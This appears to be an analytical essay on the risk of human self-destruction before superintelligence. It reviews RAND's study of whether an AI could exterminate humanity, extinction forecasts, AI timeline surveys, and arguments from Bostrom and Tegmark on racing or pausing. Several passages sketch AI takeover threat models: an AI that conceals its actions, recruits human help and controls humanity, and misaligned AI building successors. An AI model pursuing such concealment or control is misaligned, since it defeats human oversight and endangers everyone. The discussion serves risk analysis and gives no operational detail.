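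In 2025 researchers at RAND, the think tank where Kahn had worked on doomsday devices, examined whether an AI trying to exterminate humanity could succeed with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Even if the AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thinks some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

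This is a harder test than Tegmark's accidental war because it assumes an attacker who uses every weapon and wants no survivors. Vermeer's conclusion is still a judgement, with no probability attached, but it agrees with the famine models. Together they suggest that only a small share of nuclear wars, if any, would cause extinction.

### Arms limits and the cobalt bomb

The agreements that limit nuclear arsenals have weakened since Tegmark wrote. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, according to the National Academies, though by 2025 neither was fully complying. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Robock, Xia and Mian see no prospect of a successor. In May 2026, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row.

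The expiry does not by itself add any warheads, but it removes a limit on how bad a war could get. Under the treaty, the two countries could together deploy 3,100 strategic warheads, fewer than the 4,400 in the largest famine scenario. (The limit did not cover warheads in reserve or shorter-range weapons.)

The Russian underwater drone that prompted the reports of a cobalt bomb is now called Poseidon. Vladimir Putin unveiled it in 2018, and in October 2025 he announced that Russia had tested it running on nuclear power. Russia has not confirmed that it would carry a cobalt warhead.

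### Engineered pandemics

A pandemic can reach countries that nobody attacked, which makes it a more likely cause of extinction than a nuclear war. But killing the last survivors would again be difficult. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He and his team still considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because they thought a deliberate attacker could come close to killing everyone. The attacker's main obstacle would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off from the rest of the world.

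Vermeer adds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This is a problem for Tegmark, who emphasizes error and "collective stupidity". A laboratory accident could start a terrible pandemic, but nobody would then be trying to kill the survivors. An accident seems much more likely to cause extinction if somebody has already built a weapon for that purpose. Tegmark's argument therefore depends more on doomsday devices than on ordinary wars and accidents.

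AI may make a biological attack more likely. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also from RAND, argue that the AI models of the time already did. They think many safety assessments are falsely reassuring because they put too much weight on practical know-how that people supposedly cannot learn from a machine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, which draws on joint meetings with Tegmark's institute, also treats AI as changing biological, nuclear and military dangers.

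If Brent and McKelvey are right, more people could attempt an attack. That would raise the risk of mass death more clearly than the risk of extinction, because most attackers would have neither the wish nor the means to pursue every survivor. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and conceal its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Human attackers would struggle most with the last, since they would depend on the society they were destroying.

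The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of humanity could take as long as it liked to kill everyone. That is a good reply to Vermeer about AI takeover, but it does little to support Tegmark's self-destruction scenario. An AI able to control all of humanity would probably be a superintelligence, in which case the extinction would belong under his conquerors scenario.

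Vermeer's team also found that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles. Deliberately producing far more potent greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable. But Tegmark mentions a climate crisis only as something that makes a war or pandemic worse, and these findings do not rule that out.

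### Talks on autonomous weapons

No government has announced anything like Tegmark's billions of tiny killer drones. Since 2014, countries have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. The talks had not produced a treaty by the start of 2026, and the expert group working on possible rules was due to report to a review conference that November.

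A ban on machines that choose human targets by themselves would cover Tegmark's drones, but only in countries that joined it. Although the RAND team did not study drone swarms, its point about continuing after a collapse also applies to them, because someone or something would have to recharge, repair and direct the drones while they searched for the last survivors.

### Estimates of extinction by cause

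The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) summarises the results. The tournament figures below are medians.

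| Source | What counts | Period | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential | About 100 years | 0.1% | About 3% |
| Tournament experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.55% | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| RAND team | Every human dead | None given | No figure; probably some survivors | No figure; plausible |

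The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. These figures include extinction caused by AI, so they are not estimates of the self-destruction scenario.

The definitions account for some of the differences. Ord's includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if people live on for a long time. Under the tournament's definition, a world with 4,000 people left would count as extinction, although Vermeer thinks such a group might rebuild the population. Ord's period is also about 20 years longer.

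But definitions cannot explain why Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters', or why the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of 100 on the same question. Experts may know things that superforecasters do not. People may also be more likely to study a danger if they already think it is large. The organisers kept engineered pathogens out of the main tournament for fear of spreading dangerous information, and asked about them in a separate survey. Participants therefore had less chance to test each other's reasoning on the question where they disagreed most.

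The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about 50 times their figure for extinction from the same cause. Their extinction figure averages about 0.001% a year, the same as in the earlier illustration where one accidental war in 100 killed everyone.

Little evidence supports any of these numbers. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past frequency to start from, and the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions resolved within a few years. It is also hard to tell a 0.1% probability from a 0.01% one, and earlier published estimates for nuclear war ranged from 0.005% to about 1.6%. The pandemic figures may be out of date because the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so participants could not account for the capabilities AI has since gained in biology.

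## Whether the danger is a reason to build superintelligence or to wait

The likelihood of self-destruction depends partly on how long superintelligence takes to arrive. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark reports two polls of AI experts. About half of those at a 2015 conference expected AGI by 2055, and at a follow-up two years later, the date was 2047. Shortform's guide to the book, *What's superintelligent AI?*, repeats the 2055 figure.

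A much larger 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, produced the same year. Its 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's date. But they put the 50% point for automating every occupation at 2116. The two questions sound similar and the answers are almost 70 years apart, so the exact dates deserve little trust. The researchers also assumed that nothing would disrupt science, which rules out a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic.

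### Forecasts in late 2026

Some forecasters now expect the decisive steps within about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The estimate surprised them because, less than three months earlier, the chance of that much AI-driven acceleration by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

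Other experts expect AGI to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Forecasters who expected slower progress have been less accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less. In December 2024, for example, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Most forecasters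 were right, though, to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. A median of 2050 therefore looks too late, but the case for 2027 depends heavily on a recent acceleration that may not last.

The table shows what these dates would mean if all other causes of extinction together had an annual probability of 0.1%.

| Forecast | Date | Years of waiting | Chance of extinction first |
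|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's 2015 conference | 2055 | 40 | 3.9% |
| Follow-up in 2017 | 2047 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | 2050 | 24 | 2.4% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | 2027 | 1 | 0.1% |

These figures treat each date as certain and assume that superintelligence arrives at the same time as AGI or the AI researcher. The 2.4% figure for the 2026 expert survey rises to roughly 3% if we include the survey's 20% chance of no AGI this century, which would mean at least 74 more years of exposure.

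Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If they are right, humanity is by default very unlikely to destroy itself before it builds superintelligence, and self-destruction is mainly a danger for a world that chooses to wait.

### The argument for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual terms for this choice, "state risk" and "step risk," in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition. The chance of an asteroid strike, for example, is higher over a century than over a decade. A step risk comes from making a transition, and depends on how well people make it rather than how long they waited beforehand. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are state risks for a world without superintelligence, while losing control of a new superintelligence is a step risk. If a well-behaved superintelligence could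 prevent wars and stop pandemics, building it would replace these growing risks with a one-time risk.

This does not settle which danger is larger. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought in 2014 that the state risks before AI were low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a big part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was mostly undesirable. Kenzi Amodei, whose disagreements the guide summarises, raised the "Great Filter", a hypothetical obstacle that stops nearly all life from becoming a civilisation visible across space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, the state risks could be much larger than they look.

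A simple example shows what is at stake. Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that other causes of extinction have an annual probability of 0.1%. Humanity's chance of surviving a 20-year delay is 0.999^20, or about 98%, so the delay costs about 2 percentage points. Building now gives a 90% chance of survival. Building in 20 years, when the risk from superintelligence has changed to *r*, gives

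0.98 × (1 − *r*)

which is better than 90% only if *r* is below about 8.2%. The delay therefore pays if 20 years of safety work can cut the risk from 10% to 8%, but not if they can cut it only to 9%.

The 0.1% figure is higher than most published estimates. Ord's figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics add up to about 0.03% a year, so a 20-year delay would add 0.6 percentage points of risk. With the superforecasters' figures, it would add about 0.02 points, and almost any improvement in safety would justify the wait.

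An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, extends this reasoning to find the best date. If *h* is the annual extinction risk from other causes and *r*(*t*) is the risk from launching superintelligence after *t* years, humanity's chance of coming through both is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*(*t*))

Waiting helps as long as safety work raises 1 − *r* by a larger percentage each year than *h*. If the risk from superintelligence falls by a constant proportion *k* each year, the best time to launch is when it has come down to

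*h* / (*h* + *k*)

With *h* at 0.1% and *k* at 10%, the threshold is about 1%. A superintelligence that started with a 10% risk would take about 23 years to reach it. If safety work cut the risk by only 1% of its value each year, the threshold would be about 9%, and the best wait would be less than ten years. Slow safety progress is therefore a reason to launch sooner, at a higher risk, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

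The same formula could explain why governments might rush. A government cares about its own survival, and nuclear war could destroy it without killing all of humanity. If it put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year, it would accept a risk of about 9% from superintelligence, even though 1% would be the right limit for humanity. According to the essay, this has an awkward consequence for safety research. If a new technique cuts the risk from 15% to 5%, a government that would have held back now launches, exposing everyone to a 5% risk that more waiting could have reduced.

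### Bostrom's case for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) is much more favorable to building superintelligence quickly, mostly because of everyday deaths rather than the risk of extinction. He counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

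In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, it cures ageing and they can expect 1,400 more years, the figure he gets by holding everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

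When Bostrom includes the option of waiting for safer AI, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He often favours moving quickly until AGI is available and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would pause that late because safety researchers would then have the real system to test.

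The danger behind these results is ordinary death, at about 2.5% a year, 25 times the extinction risk in the 20-year example. Putting 2.5% into the earlier formula as *h*, with safety improving by 10% a year, raises the acceptable risk from 1% to 20%. Someone who wants humanity to survive but does not count ordinary deaths as a harm of delay cannot use Bostrom's numbers. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but set this aside for future work that "might never get done".

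Critics worry about how people will use the paper. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter expects people to quote the surgery comparison in favour of acceleration, even though the paper makes no policy recommendation. A defender replied that the paper's narrow moral stance was not the right one all things considered, but could be part of a more plausible view.

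### How AI changes the other risks

The 20-year example treats the risk from other causes as fixed, but advancing AI may raise it. Bostrom himself expects that systems close to AGI could let more people make new bioweapons, enable vast drone swarms, disrupt politics or raise the stakes between great powers enough to trigger a major war. If the annual risk tripled to 0.3%, a 20-year delay would add almost 6 percentage points of risk instead of 2.

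Tegmark's scenario complicates both the case for building superintelligence and the case for waiting. A pause just short of superintelligence would leave the world with dangerous AI tools and no superintelligence to defend against them. An earlier pause would avoid some of those tools, but safety researchers would have to work without the systems they most need to study. Racing to build superintelligence would still take the world through the same dangerous period, but faster.

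The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the effect. It covers catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is far short of extinction. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. If AI progresses rapidly, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

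That leaves about 5% for causes unrelated to AI. In the slow world, experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which also leaves about 5% for everything else. Medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, but these experts do not seem to expect rapid AI progress to protect people much from other catastrophes. The argument for speed assumes that it would, at least once AI reaches superintelligence. The panel's rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans, might stop short of superintelligence.

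Another argument is that faster technological progress in general makes humanity safer. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner, who suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", when people can already make weapons that could end civilisation but are still too poor to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger for a while but shorten the period. This fits Tegmark's point that a lack of technology also causes problems, but it is an argument for growth, which need not come from superintelligence.

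### Tegmark's argument for waiting

Tegmark's later campaigning shows that he does not regard self-destruction as a reason to hurry. In March 2023 he supported an open letter in which FLI asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In October 2025 he backed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

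He believes people can get the benefits of AI from tools they control, such as systems that help find new medicines, without building a superintelligence. If he is right, the argument for speed is much weaker. Controllable tools might also speed up vaccine development or help inspectors verify arms agreements, which would lower the state risks without taking the step of building superintelligence. Halving the annual risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05% would roughly halve the risk of extinction during a 20-year delay, and it would help whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

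Controllable tools can still do harm, which is a weakness in Tegmark's position. A terrorist can use a tool that obeys its operator, and a tool good enough to design vaccines may be good enough to design pathogens. Tegmark's position therefore requires strict limits on who can use the most dangerous tools, as well as a ban on superintelligence.

A ban could also bring back the dangers it was meant to avoid, and Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Countries might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. An exemption for national security might push AI work into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the ban, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. Enforcement might require a powerful control apparatus, which would move the world towards Tegmark's "1984" scenario. A temporary ban might also quietly become permanent.

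Tegmark's 2017 arithmetic counts most against his position if the ban is permanent, because the waiting would never end. But the 2025 call set conditions for lifting the prohibition, so the arithmetic should be applied to a delay of unknown length. Over a few decades, the danger of self-destruction is a fairly weak reason to hurry, unless other extinction risks are far higher than the published estimates or safety research would achieve almost nothing in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues, who expect the shortest wait, also want a pause. They think AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human goals, and that letting a misaligned one build its own successors would be extremely dangerous.

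### Whether it matters if AI replaces humanity

These calculations all treat extinction caused by AI as just as bad as any other extinction, and not everyone would agree. In the conquerors and descendants scenarios, AIs outlive humanity and may spread through space. Someone who thinks AIs could be worthy heirs, with experiences and achievements of their own, will rank self-destruction below both of these scenarios. Someone who cares only about humans may see no difference, or may even prefer a quick end in a war to a slow one under hostile machines.

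The first view depends on what the AIs would be like. If they were unconscious, nobody would enjoy the future they built, and it might be worth no more than an empty planet. An AI that killed humanity to make more computer chips would be a poor heir to human culture even if it were conscious.

The ranking affects how long to wait. If a future run by AIs after human extinction would be worth half as much as one with humans in it, safety work in the 20-year example would have to cut the risk from superintelligence from 10% to about 6.2%, rather than 8.2%, to justify the delay. This is because an AI takeover would lose only half the future's value, while a nuclear war that killed everyone would lose all of it. Valuing AI descendants is therefore a reason to be less cautious about AI and more cautious about other threats to human survival.

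### What the public thinks about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people share Tegmark's view that losing the last 10% of humanity would be far worse than the number of deaths alone would make it. Their 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and students in Britain.

The main experiment adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who chose the second and third counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

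The researchers randomly gave other participants one of four different versions. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long future. The last described that future as very long and better than today in every way, without wars, crime or depression.

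| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most people did not share Tegmark's view when asked the basic question, but most did when the researchers described a wonderful future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes later. The higher figures for zebras and, in Britain, for sterilisation fit this explanation, because both versions make the immediate suffering less vivid. The researchers also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Among those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even without a description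 of the future.

The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the Oxford students who got the basic question. In the last version, a recovery and a near-perfect future are also guaranteed, but no one can promise either after a real catastrophe. The study therefore shows that people's judgement depends on what they expect of the future. It does not show that they would agree with Tegmark if they thought harder. It also did not test whether people think AI successors would make extinction less bad.

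People who judge extinction mainly by the number of deaths have a reason to accept something like Bostrom's 2026 approach, which gives heavy weight to the millions who die of disease and old age during a delay. People who think extinction is uniquely bad have more reason to wait until superintelligence is very safe, provided that the other risks stay low.

How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends on how researchers ask. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of Americans in one study agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. But when Americans in another study ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and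 said the chance would have to be 30% for prevention to deserve first place.
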